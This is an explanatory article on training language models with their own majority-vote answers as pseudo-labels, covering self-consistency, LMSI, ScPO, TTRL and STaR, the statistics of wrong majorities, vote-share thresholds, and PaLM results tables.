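# Self-consistency and majority voting as training labels for self-improving language models: LMSI, SEALONG and related methods compared

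## How a model can be trained on its own answers without an answer key

Training a language model to solve problems usually requires an answer key that people have written or checked. Since 2022 researchers have developed methods that need only the questions. The model answers each question several times, a program finds the answer that agrees best with the others, and training treats that answer, usually called a pseudo-label, as if it were correct. These methods include LMSI, ScPO, SEALONG and TTRL, which differ mainly in how they use the pseudo-label. They all rely on the fact that the answer that agrees best with the others tends to be better than one picked at random, and where this doesn't hold, they train the model on its own mistakes.

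### Many answers to one question

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same question gets the same answer every time. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. For example, if one token has an 80% chance and the only alternative has 20%, the first token's chance rises to about 94% at temperature 0.5 and drops to about 67% at temperature 2.

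Sampling makes the most difference when the model writes a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before its final answer. One different token early on can change the reasoning that follows, so two samples may end in different answers or reach the same answer by different steps.

A word problem from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) shows both. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four entrees at $20 each, and tips 20% of the total. How much do they spend? The food costs $90 and the tip is $18, so the answer is $108. One faulty chain of thought omits the appetizer, adds a 20% tip to $80 and arrives at $96. Suppose a model answers this question eight times, and five chains end in $108, two in $96 and one in $100. The majority answer, meaning the most frequent final answer even if it has under half the votes, is $108. Its vote share, the fraction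 of samples that end in it, is five eighths, or 62.5%.

Returning the majority answer in place of a single output is a way of answering called self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced. They prompted a model with a few worked examples, sampled *m* chains of thought, read off the final answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, and chose

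$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is simply the answer with the highest count. The reasoning itself has no say in the choice. Their hypothesis was that a problem usually allows several correct lines of reasoning, all of which meet at the one right answer, while mistakes scatter over many wrong ones.

Majority voting produced large gains for the models of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples at temperature 0.7. Much weaker models gained fewer percentage points. The 20-billion-parameter UL2, for example, went from 4.1% to 7.3%. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the whole output did no better than plain counting, with PaLM scoring 74.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that majority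 answers with higher vote shares were more often correct, so vote share gives some indication of an answer's reliability.

These figures date from 2022, and on easy tests the gap has since nearly closed. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, measured Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, at 98% with one sample and 99.6% with 15, although a second model combined the 15 answers instead of a majority vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared one sample with eight on the same test. Models that reason at length before answering gained 1.1 percentage points, and other models gained 3.5. Most of that difference comes from the reasoning models' higher starting scores, since the error rate fell by about a quarter in both groups. Switching on the reasoning mode of an otherwise unchanged model also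 made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match, which fits less well with the scattering hypothesis.

### From the vote to a better single answer

Self-consistency requires the model to generate one output per vote for every new question. In their conclusion, Wang and colleagues suggested using the vote to produce training data, so that the model gives the better answer in a single run. In the restaurant problem, an output picked at random from the eight has a 62.5% chance of being right, whereas the majority answer is right. If training can raise the model's probability of reaching 108 close to one, a single output will do as well as the vote did.

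Huang and colleagues identified this gap in accuracy between one output and a vote over many as room for improvement through training. Their method, LMSI, fine-tunes a model on the reasoning that led to the majority answer. It raised PaLM's single-chain accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost exactly the accuracy of majority voting before training. The gap can also be used to judge which questions are worth training on. Voting adds nothing when all eight samples already agree, and training on the majority answer makes the model worse when that answer is wrong.

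The methods share a loop of five steps:

1. Collect questions without answers. They may come from an existing dataset, or the model may write new ones itself.
2. Sample several outputs for each question from the current model.
3. Score each output by its agreement with the others. For short answers the score is the number of votes; for summaries and other long outputs, a rule called minimum Bayes risk uses the average similarity to the other samples.
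4. Select or weight the outputs by that score, for instance by dropping every question whose majority answer has too few votes.
5. Update the model on the result, then stop or return to step 2 with the updated model.

The methods differ in how often they repeat the cycle of sampling answers and training on them. LMSI samples and trains once in its main experiments, ScPO runs two rounds, and TTRL keeps taking new votes throughout training.

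There are three main options for the update in step 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text into three corresponding stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given target outputs by raising the probability of the target's next token at each position. In the restaurant problem, the targets are the five chains of thought that end in 108, and the other three outputs are discarded. The answers 96 and 100 become rarer only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

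Preference optimisation takes a pair of outputs and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on human preferences, then trained the language model against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which computes the update directly from the pair. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself and changes it most on pairs it currently ranks the wrong way round. It was designed for human preferences, but votes can also supply the pairs. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes the output with the most votes as preferred and the one with the fewest as rejected. It weights the pair by the difference in votes divided by the number of samples. In the restaurant problem, one of the five chains that end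 in 108 is preferred to the chain that ends in 100, with a weight of (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The two chains that end in 96 are not used.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete outputs, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the update makes highly rewarded rollouts more likely. For mathematics, the reward normally comes from a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. TTRL uses the majority answer as the key, so the five rollouts that end in 108 receive 1 and the other three receive 0. Common algorithms then subtract the group's average reward, here 0.625, from each reward. Before any rescaling, this gives 0.375 for each rollout that ends in 108, which makes it more likely, and -0.625 for each of the others, which makes it less likely. Unlike the preference pair, this update uses all eight outputs, including the two that end in 96.

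That difference matters when the majority is wrong. If the correct answer were 96 and the eight votes were the same, SFT would copy five wrong solutions. The preference pair would train the model to favor 108 over 100, both wrong, and would omit the correct solutions. Reinforcement learning would make the two correct solutions less likely.

### Self-training before language models

The idea is much older than language models. In the survey *Self-Training* (2022), Amini, Feofanov and colleagues describe self-training as one of the earliest approaches to learning from a mix of labelled and unlabelled data. A classifier learns from the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. Predictions above a confidence threshold join the training set as pseudo-labels, and a new classifier learns from the enlarged set. This repeats until no remaining unlabelled example passes the threshold.

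The threshold is essential. Amini and colleagues note that if the classifier labelled everything at once, the retrained classifier would perform just like the original, because it would have learned only what the original already predicted. Similarly, fine-tuning on all eight restaurant answers would on average change nothing, since the model already produces 108, 96 and 100 in roughly those proportions. Any new signal has to come from selecting answers, in this case by keeping the five and dropping the three.

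Lee (2013) made the term pseudo-label familiar in deep learning with *Pseudo-Label*, which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits as the first application of the technique to deep learning for images. Lee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits using 600 labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, he treated the digit to which the network currently gave the highest probability as the true label. The error rate on test images fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and increased it gradually, because too much weight too early disturbed the learning from real labels. He also pointed out that the method has the same effect as penalising uncertainty, because it pushes the network to put nearly all its probability on one digit.

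Lee's network learned from true labels alongside its own guesses, so the true labels partly counteracted wrong guesses. The purely unsupervised methods for language models train only on the majority vote. Amini and colleagues describe a known problem in which one mistaken pseudo-label leads to others, and without true labels there is less to stop it. However, the majority-vote pseudo-label is better than a single guess because it pools many separate attempts at reasoning.

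### Keeping the answer key, or asking the model to judge

The most closely related language-model method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), still uses an answer key. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write a chain of thought and an answer for each question, and kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer. Where the model failed, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked again, then stored any successful reasoning as if there had been no hint. They fine-tuned the original model on the whole collection, generated new reasoning with the improved model, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off. With STaR, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline but criticises it for often damaging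 calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

Zelikman and colleagues observed that STaR's filter amounts to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Training on the majority answer is STaR with the answer key replaced by a vote. Both filters would keep the same five of the eight restaurant outputs. When the majority answer is wrong, STaR discards it but the vote keeps it. Neither filter checks the reasoning, so a chain that reaches the right number through faulty steps can pass both.

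A model can also grade its own answers in place of a key. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. Two rounds raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a test of instruction-following from 9.94% to 20.44%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor on mathematics, and tries to improve them by having the model judge individual steps.

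Prasad and colleagues attribute the weakness of self-judging to the difficulty of checking one's own solution to a complex problem. To mark down the answer 96, the model has to notice the missing appetizer, which it overlooked when it wrote the solution. Counting answers works without noticing the mistake, as long as the mistake is less common than the correct calculation. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that models tend to favour their own output and that writing out the judgements takes considerable computation. But a judge can score a translation or a piece of advice, whereas a plain vote works only where a program can tell that two answers are the same.

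## When the most common answer is the correct one

How often the majority answer is wrong depends on how the model spreads its answers. The simplest case is a question with two possible answers. Let *ρ* (rho) be the chance that one sample is correct, and let nine samples vote. The majority answer is correct when at least five of the nine samples are, which has probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\,\rho^{k}(1-\rho)^{9-k}.$$

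This probability is 0.733 at *ρ* = 0.6, where the vote is right more often than a single sample, and 0.267 at *ρ* = 0.4, where it is right less often. With 101 votes, the probability is 0.979 at *ρ* = 0.6 and 0.021 at *ρ* = 0.4.

When a question has two possible answers, the accuracy of self-consistency rises steadily with the number of samples if *ρ* is above one half and falls steadily if it is below. Average accuracy over a whole test therefore rises only if the gains outweigh the losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the steady rise as a property of self-consistency, but for two-answer questions it holds only when *ρ* is above one half.

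The calculation assumes independent votes, and samples from a fixed model on a fixed question are independent because each is a fresh random draw. But they all share the same *ρ*, so if the model tends to misread a question, every sample has that tendency, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it.

### Two sources of wrong labels

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of a majority label into two parts. Population-majority bias occurs when the answer the model would give most often over infinitely many samples is wrong. Finite-rollout variation occurs when the sampled votes happen to favour a different answer from that one.

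For a given question, let *B* be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the chance that a vote of *m* samples misses the population majority. With two possible answers, the chance *U* that the label is wrong is

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V.$$

When *B* = 0, this expression reduces to *V*, because the label is wrong only if the vote doesn't pick the model's most likely answer. When *B* = 1, it becomes 1 − *V*, because the most likely answer is wrong and, with two possible answers, the label is correct only if the vote picks the other one by chance.

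| *ρ* | Votes | *B* | *V* | *U* (chance of a wrong label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 101 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 1 | 0.267 | 0.733 |
| 0.4 | 101 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.979 |

More votes shrink *V* and leave *B* alone. A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how large *V* can be:

$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\,\left|\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|^{2}\right).$$

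The bound is loose. For 101 votes at *ρ* = 0.6, it gives 0.13, while the true value is 0.021. But it shows that the variation from using a finite number of rollouts shrinks exponentially as votes are added, at a rate that depends on how far *ρ* is from one half. When *ρ* is close to one half, the vote needs many samples; at *ρ* = 0.51, it takes nearly 7,000 to be right 95% of the time.

As the number of votes per question grows, the share of wrong labels across a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the probability *ρ* that a sample is correct is 0.6 on 80% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. A single sample is correct 56% of the time, nine votes give 64% correct labels, and 101 votes give about 79%, but more votes cannot raise the share above 80%.

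*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) estimated this ceiling for real models, using at least 80 answers per problem. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, the ceiling was 90.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0% for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, so unlimited voting would give a wrong answer on the other 10% and 27% of problems. A weighted vote that combined the two models had a ceiling of 93.3%, which was possible because they did not fail on all the same problems.

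Researchers can use statistical tests to decide when to stop sampling, but these too address only the variation that comes from sampling a finite number of rollouts. *CITE* (2026), for example, describes a procedure that certifies which answer the model is most likely to give, with a chosen limit on the risk of error, but that answer can still be wrong.

### More than two possible answers

Most questions allow many wrong answers, so the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than the most common wrong answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) derives this from the law of large numbers. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving that answer, so the most probable answer wins.

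A model might reach the correct answer to the restaurant problem, $108, only 30% of the time. If the other 70% of its answers are arithmetic errors spread evenly over 14 amounts, each wrong amount gets about 5%, and $108 wins almost any vote of 100 samples. If instead 40% of its answers leave out the appetizer and come to $96, and the remaining 30% are scattered, $108 wins only about a tenth of such votes, even though it is as common as before. With more samples, it would win even fewer.

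The accuracy of single samples is not enough to predict the accuracy of the vote. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) illustrates this with a pool of 20 responses, eight of them correct. The correct answer wins if the 12 wrong responses split six and six between two answers, but loses if all 12 give the same answer.

The formula for *U* also changes slightly. When there are many possible answers and the most popular one is wrong, a vote that doesn't select it may select another wrong answer, so *U* can be higher than 1 − *V*. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two most popular answers instead of the distance from one half.

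In practice, a correct answer can win with under half the votes. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, a model without the usual tuning to follow instructions, on MATH-500. Single samples were correct 29.8% of the time, but the majority answer was correct on 64.4% of the problems. Even if every correct sample had come from the problems that the vote got right, correct samples would have averaged only about 46% of the votes on those problems (29.8 divided by 64.4), so the wrong answers must have been well scattered.

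### How far wrong answers scatter

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the hypothesis that mistakes are spread across different answers, and calls them random errors. The table compares this hypothesis with Althoubi's measurements of how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. It shows the rates for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off and on, and the rate expected if every wrong answer were equally likely.

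| Test | Possible answers | Match rate if chosen evenly | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,000 whole numbers | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| MATH-500 | no fixed list | near 0 | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 options | 0.111 | 0.601 | 0.748 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 options | 0.333 | 0.650 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other far more often than they would if spread evenly across the possible answers, so the errors are not random. How much this hurts majority voting depends on the test. With reasoning off, the AIME match rate is what seven equally popular wrong answers would produce, so a correct answer can win with a fairly small share of the votes. With reasoning on, the GPQA Diamond rate is about what would result if one wrong option collected 87% of the errors and another collected the rest. The correct answer would then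 need nearly half the votes to win.

Althoubi also counted how often the vote succeeded when fewer than half of eight samples were correct. The vote was correct in 9.8% of these cases for models that reason at length and 14.4% for the others, a difference too small to be conclusive. These cases include questions on which no sample was correct, where the vote could not succeed. Even so, success was rare, probably because tuned models like these repeat the same wrong answers more than OctoThinker does. But reasoning at length also had a larger benefit, cutting the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over two sizes of Qwen3 and five tests.

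Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 hard questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on individual questions can be larger than the losses. Voting pushes the chance of a correct answer toward 0% when the most common answer is wrong and toward 100% when it is right. If the most common answer is wrong, the correct one had less than a 50% chance to begin with, so the loss is always under 50 points, while the largest gain was 70. The Qwen results are more informative, since Llama's single-sample accuracy is close to the 25% that guessing would achieve.

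Unlucky draws don't explain wrong majorities like these. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, published with *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). The study first simulated a model that is equally accurate on every question and chooses evenly among the wrong options. In three of four comparisons on GPQA Diamond, the simulated model produced wrong majorities at most 0.6% of the time, and in the fourth 8.8%. The real models' rates were between 42% and 60%.

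They then gave each question its own accuracy and preferred wrong answers, estimated from separate runs. Independent votes based on these estimates reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement within wrong majorities on GPQA Diamond, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five open-weight models under a single fixed procedure, the votes reproduced nearly all of it. The simplest explanation is population-majority bias, meaning that the models consistently favour a particular wrong answer on many questions.

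### Vote share as a measure of confidence

Without an answer key, researchers can measure the vote share but not *B*. They therefore need to know how often majority answers with a given vote share are correct.

Vote share is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that majority answers with 60% of the votes are correct on 60% of questions. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives a small example. Of 20 questions with a top vote share of 60%, the majority answer is correct on 12, as calibration requires. Of 20 questions with a top share of 80%, it is correct on 15, one short of the required 16. Because calibration describes groups of questions, it can't be used to identify which of the 20 labels are wrong. Discarding doubtful labels doesn't require calibration, only that accuracy rises with vote share.

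On mathematics problems, the most common answer is usually more likely to be correct when more samples agree on it. For *RESTRAIN*, Yu and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker on DAPO-MATH, a large set of training problems. They grouped the problems by how many samples gave the most common answer, then checked each group against the answer key. For both models, accuracy rose with the size of the majority and was very low where the majority was small. In a later check on Qwen3-4B-Base, after training with part of their method, accuracy fell almost linearly as the majority shrank. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar rise with PaLM on GSM8K.

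Yu and colleagues also plotted how often at least one of the 64 samples was correct. This rate was well above the accuracy of the majority answer, so on many problems the model had produced the correct answer, but a wrong answer was more common. The rate dropped steeply too at the smallest majorities, where often none of the samples was correct.

Other measurements on short answers also link agreement to accuracy. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats this link as a built-in advantage of voting, and reports that its agreement score is about as well calibrated as vote share on MATH and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Althoubi found that for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time with reasoning on and 95% with it off.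 On the other four tests combined, the figures were about 81% and 87%.

Multiple choice is harder, partly because of guessing. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question still picks the correct option a quarter of the time, and no signal in its own output separates a lucky guess from knowledge. By Althoubi's estimate, 53% of the correct answers that Google's Gemma-3-12B gave on GPQA Diamond were lucky guesses. Bahuguna's results on the same test show how weak the link can become:

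| Vote share of the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B: questions | Correct | Llama-3-8B: questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 50% to under 75% | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

For Qwen, only the group of answers with the most votes is noticeably more accurate than the rest, and even there barely half of the labels are correct. The answers with the most votes are the least accurate for Llama.

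Ding's data show a similar difference between formats. For each model and prompting style, Ding computed the rank correlation between vote share and whether the majority answer was correct, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive in every case, but only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

### What a threshold removes

The common response to doubtful labels is to keep a question only if the top answer's vote share passes a threshold. Suppose there are two possible answers, nine samples vote, and the threshold is seven votes. If each sample is correct with probability *ρ* = 0.6, about 26% of questions pass, and 90% of those have the correct label, up from 73% without the threshold. At *ρ* = 0.4, the same 26% pass, but 90% of those have the wrong label. Like a larger vote, the threshold reduces the variation from finite sampling, and so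 makes a wrong favourite look more reliable.

On real questions, a threshold can also reduce population-majority bias, but only to the extent that the model's strong preferences are right more often than its weak ones. For Qwen2.5-7B in Bahuguna's data, a threshold of 75% raises label accuracy from 37% to 53%, but it keeps only 59 of the 198 questions and discards 42 of the 73 correct labels. For Llama-3-8B, the same threshold keeps 35 questions and lowers label accuracy from 31% to 29%. Prasad and colleagues compared several thresholds when they developed ScPO, because the best balance between the number of labels and their accuracy is hard to know in advance.

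Some methods require more than a high vote share. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if the votes are concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the other answers. This guards against near-ties, which a plain count can decide by chance, but a wrong answer with a large lead still passes.

Thresholds also favour easy questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so a filter that works will mostly remove hard questions. The questions it keeps leave the least room for improvement. If 95% of samples give the correct answer, training can add at most five points, but if the correct answer wins with 35%, training can add up to 65. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning on majority answers, questions with high agreement had almost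 no wrong labels but produced only weak updates, while questions with low agreement produced strong updates from unreliable labels.

### Confident errors

A vote-share threshold can't filter out a wrong answer that nearly every sample gives. If two questions each receive 60 votes for one answer and four for another, any rule based only on the votes has to treat them the same way, even if the majority is right on one question and wrong on the other. For this reason, Wang and colleagues (2026) use vote share as a measure of how stable a label is under resampling, and conclude that population-majority bias can't in general be identified without outside information.

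Such errors are common on hard multiple-choice questions. In Ding's study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1's majority answer reached a vote share of at least 80% in 77% of the results on GPQA Diamond, and 48% of those high-share answers were wrong. These prompts did not ask for a chain of thought, so the figure is a poor guide to methods that sample full reasoning. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for reasoning cut the error rate among high-share answers from 39% to 28%. Ding notes that a few questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some answers counted as errors may be correct.

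Part of this agreement came from the order in which the options were listed. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across orders on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Resampling the original question would not have revealed this, because the options are in the same order for every sample.

Asking a different model is of limited help because different models can make the same mistakes. On 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, nearly twice as often as their general preferences among wrong options would predict. Bahuguna describes a similar result for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. The models answered about 90% of these correctly, but rewording the question left 60% of the remaining errors largely unchanged, and the two models shared such errors 3.5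 times as often as they would by chance.

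## Fine-tuning on reasoning that reaches the majority answer: LMSI

LMSI (Language Model Self-Improved) trains on every question, even when the majority answer received few votes. Huang and colleagues tried it in 2022 on PaLM-540B, using only the questions from the training sets of six tests. These are GSM8K; DROP, which has questions about numbers in a passage; ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which have multiple-choice science questions; and ANLI-A2 and ANLI-A3, in which the model decides whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

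### How LMSI builds its training data

PaLM read a few worked examples, then wrote 32 chains of thought for each question at temperature 0.7. A program found the majority answer, and every chain that ended in it became a training target. To keep the model from depending on one style of prompt, Huang and colleagues turned each chain into four training examples:

| What the model reads | What it learns to write |
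|---|---|
| Worked examples with reasoning, then the question | Reasoning and answer |
| Examples with answers only, then the question | Answer only |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | Reasoning and answer |
| The question alone | Answer only |

One question can therefore yield up to 128 training examples. For the main results, Huang and colleagues trained a separate copy of PaLM for each test, for 10,000 steps with 32 examples per step.

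A question contributes more training examples when its majority answer has more votes. In the restaurant problem, five of the eight chains end in $108, so the question supplies 20 training examples. It would supply 32 if all eight chains agreed, and only eight if the top answer had two votes. This weighting reduces the harm from wrong labels as long as wrong majorities tend to be smaller than correct ones. Suppose that 20% of the questions have a wrong majority answer with 12 of 32 votes, and the rest have a correct one with 28. Wrong answers then make up about 10% of the training examples instead of 20%.

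The weighting also favours easy questions. When all 32 chains agree, the two formats with reasoning train the model to do what it already does. The answer-only formats still train it to do something new, which is to give the answer without writing out the steps.

LMSI's filter, like STaR's, accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. One of the worked examples in the GSM8K prompt contains such a mistake. A man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then two more, and the solution computes 35 − 2 = 35 before giving the correct answer, 33. The filter would accept a chain like this, as well as a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question.

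### What PaLM gained

The table shows accuracy before and after training, first for a single chain of thought and then for a majority vote.

| Test | One chain, before | One chain, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
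| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

Single-chain accuracy rose on all six tests, by 3.1 to 17.0 percentage points. Voted accuracy also rose on all six, by 1.1 to 7.7 points. On GSM8K, voting over five answers from the trained model was more accurate than voting over 32 from the untrained one.

After LMSI training, a single reasoning chain is more accurate than the original model's majority vote on three of the six tests, by 3.0 points on OpenBookQA, 0.8 on ANLI-A2 and 3.9 on ANLI-A3. On GSM8K, DROP and ARC-Challenge, it comes within two points of the vote without passing it. Only the latter three results fit the view that LMSI just teaches the model to give in one chain the answer it would have reached by voting, since the old vote's accuracy would then be a ceiling.

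Distillation alone also can't easily explain the higher voted accuracy. Adding votes beyond 15 made little difference on GSM8K before or after training, so near-ties can't account for most of the 7.7-point gain. On some test questions, the model's most common answer must have changed from wrong to right. The test questions weren't in the training data, so training on correct labels for other questions could help the model answer ones its majority had previously gotten wrong.

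Some of these gains may not come from better reasoning. On the three tests where a single chain from the trained model beat the untrained model's majority vote, the trained model also beat that vote when it answered without any reasoning, scoring 92.0% on OpenBookQA, 64.8% on ANLI-A2 and 66.9% on ANLI-A3. Training on thousands of questions may instead have taught PaLM the conventions of these tests, such as when ANLI treats a statement as neither supported nor contradicted. But on GSM8K, accuracy without reasoning rose only from 17.9% to 32.2%, so the model still needed to write out the steps.

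### Which parts of the method matter

Huang and colleagues justified training without a threshold by plotting vote share against accuracy for the GSM8K training questions. Majority answers with more votes were more often correct, and wrong ones tended to come from fewer chains, so they added little noise to the training data. However, the plot covers only GSM8K, and Bahuguna and Ding found that the link between vote share and accuracy can be much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

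The reasoning in the training data mattered more than the answers. When Huang and colleagues trained on just the two answer-only formats, single-chain accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. Training on all four formats raised it to 73.5%. The majority answers were the same in both cases, so about 70% of the gain depended on including the reasoning.

They also tested whether PaLM could write its own training questions. They prompted it with several questions drawn from a set of ten real GSM8K problems, and it continued the list with new ones. Only this part of LMSI filtered by vote share, keeping just the new questions with a highly consistent answer. Training on them raised single-chain accuracy to 66.2% and voted accuracy to 78.1%. The single-chain gain was more than half of the gain from training on the real questions.

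To test transfer, Huang and colleagues trained one model on all six sets together and evaluated it on tests it had not trained on. Single-chain accuracy rose on all of them:

| Test | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA | Algebra, multiple choice | 35.8% | 39.0% |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 79.0% | 82.8% |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions on general knowledge | 75.3% | 77.8% |
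| ANLI-A1 | Does a statement follow from a passage? | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| RTE | Does a statement follow from a passage? | 79.1% | 80.1% |
| MNLI (two versions) | Does a statement follow from a passage? | 72.0% / 74.0% | 81.8% / 82.2% |

The largest gains came on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which closely resemble the two ANLI sets in the training data. On AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE, which Huang and colleagues consider significantly different from the training tasks, the gains were 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0 points.

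The data that PaLM-540B generated also improved smaller versions of PaLM. Single-chain accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.0% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.7% to 57.4% for the 62-billion-parameter model. Each fine-tuned model beat the next larger model that had not been fine-tuned on this data. But the smaller models learned from a much stronger model's answers, so the results don't show that a small model can improve itself.

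Training also changed the best temperature for voting. Huang and colleagues sampled at 0.7 before LMSI, but afterwards 1.2 worked best of the four temperatures they tried on GSM8K and DROP. They believe training had made the model's outputs less varied, so it needed more randomness to produce different reasoning chains. Loss of diversity becomes a bigger problem the longer a model trains on its own majority answers.

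### LMSI on smaller models

Apart from Prasad and colleagues' rerun on Llama-3 as a baseline for ScPO, there is little evidence on how LMSI works for smaller models, and most of it is discouraging. Huang and colleagues applied the method to the 20-billion-parameter UL2, with 40 chains per question. Single-chain accuracy changed by −0.5 to +1.0 points on the six tests.

"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" attributes UL2's small gains to the model's limited capacity, but on some tests wrong labels are a simpler explanation. Before fine-tuning, UL2's majority answer was correct on only 6.4% of GSM8K test questions. If it did about as well on the training questions, more than 90% of the labels were wrong. On the two ANLI sets, the majority answer was correct about 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

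Yu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations*, reported worse results for LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to four kinds of reasoning problem, then applied LMSI. Accuracy fell from 16.8% to 4.3% on arithmetic with nested brackets and from 29.9% to 13.0% on questions about dates. It fell slightly on sorting words and rose slightly on logic puzzles. This version of LMSI kept only chains with correct answers, so wrong labels can't explain the losses, and the experiment doesn't test majority voting.

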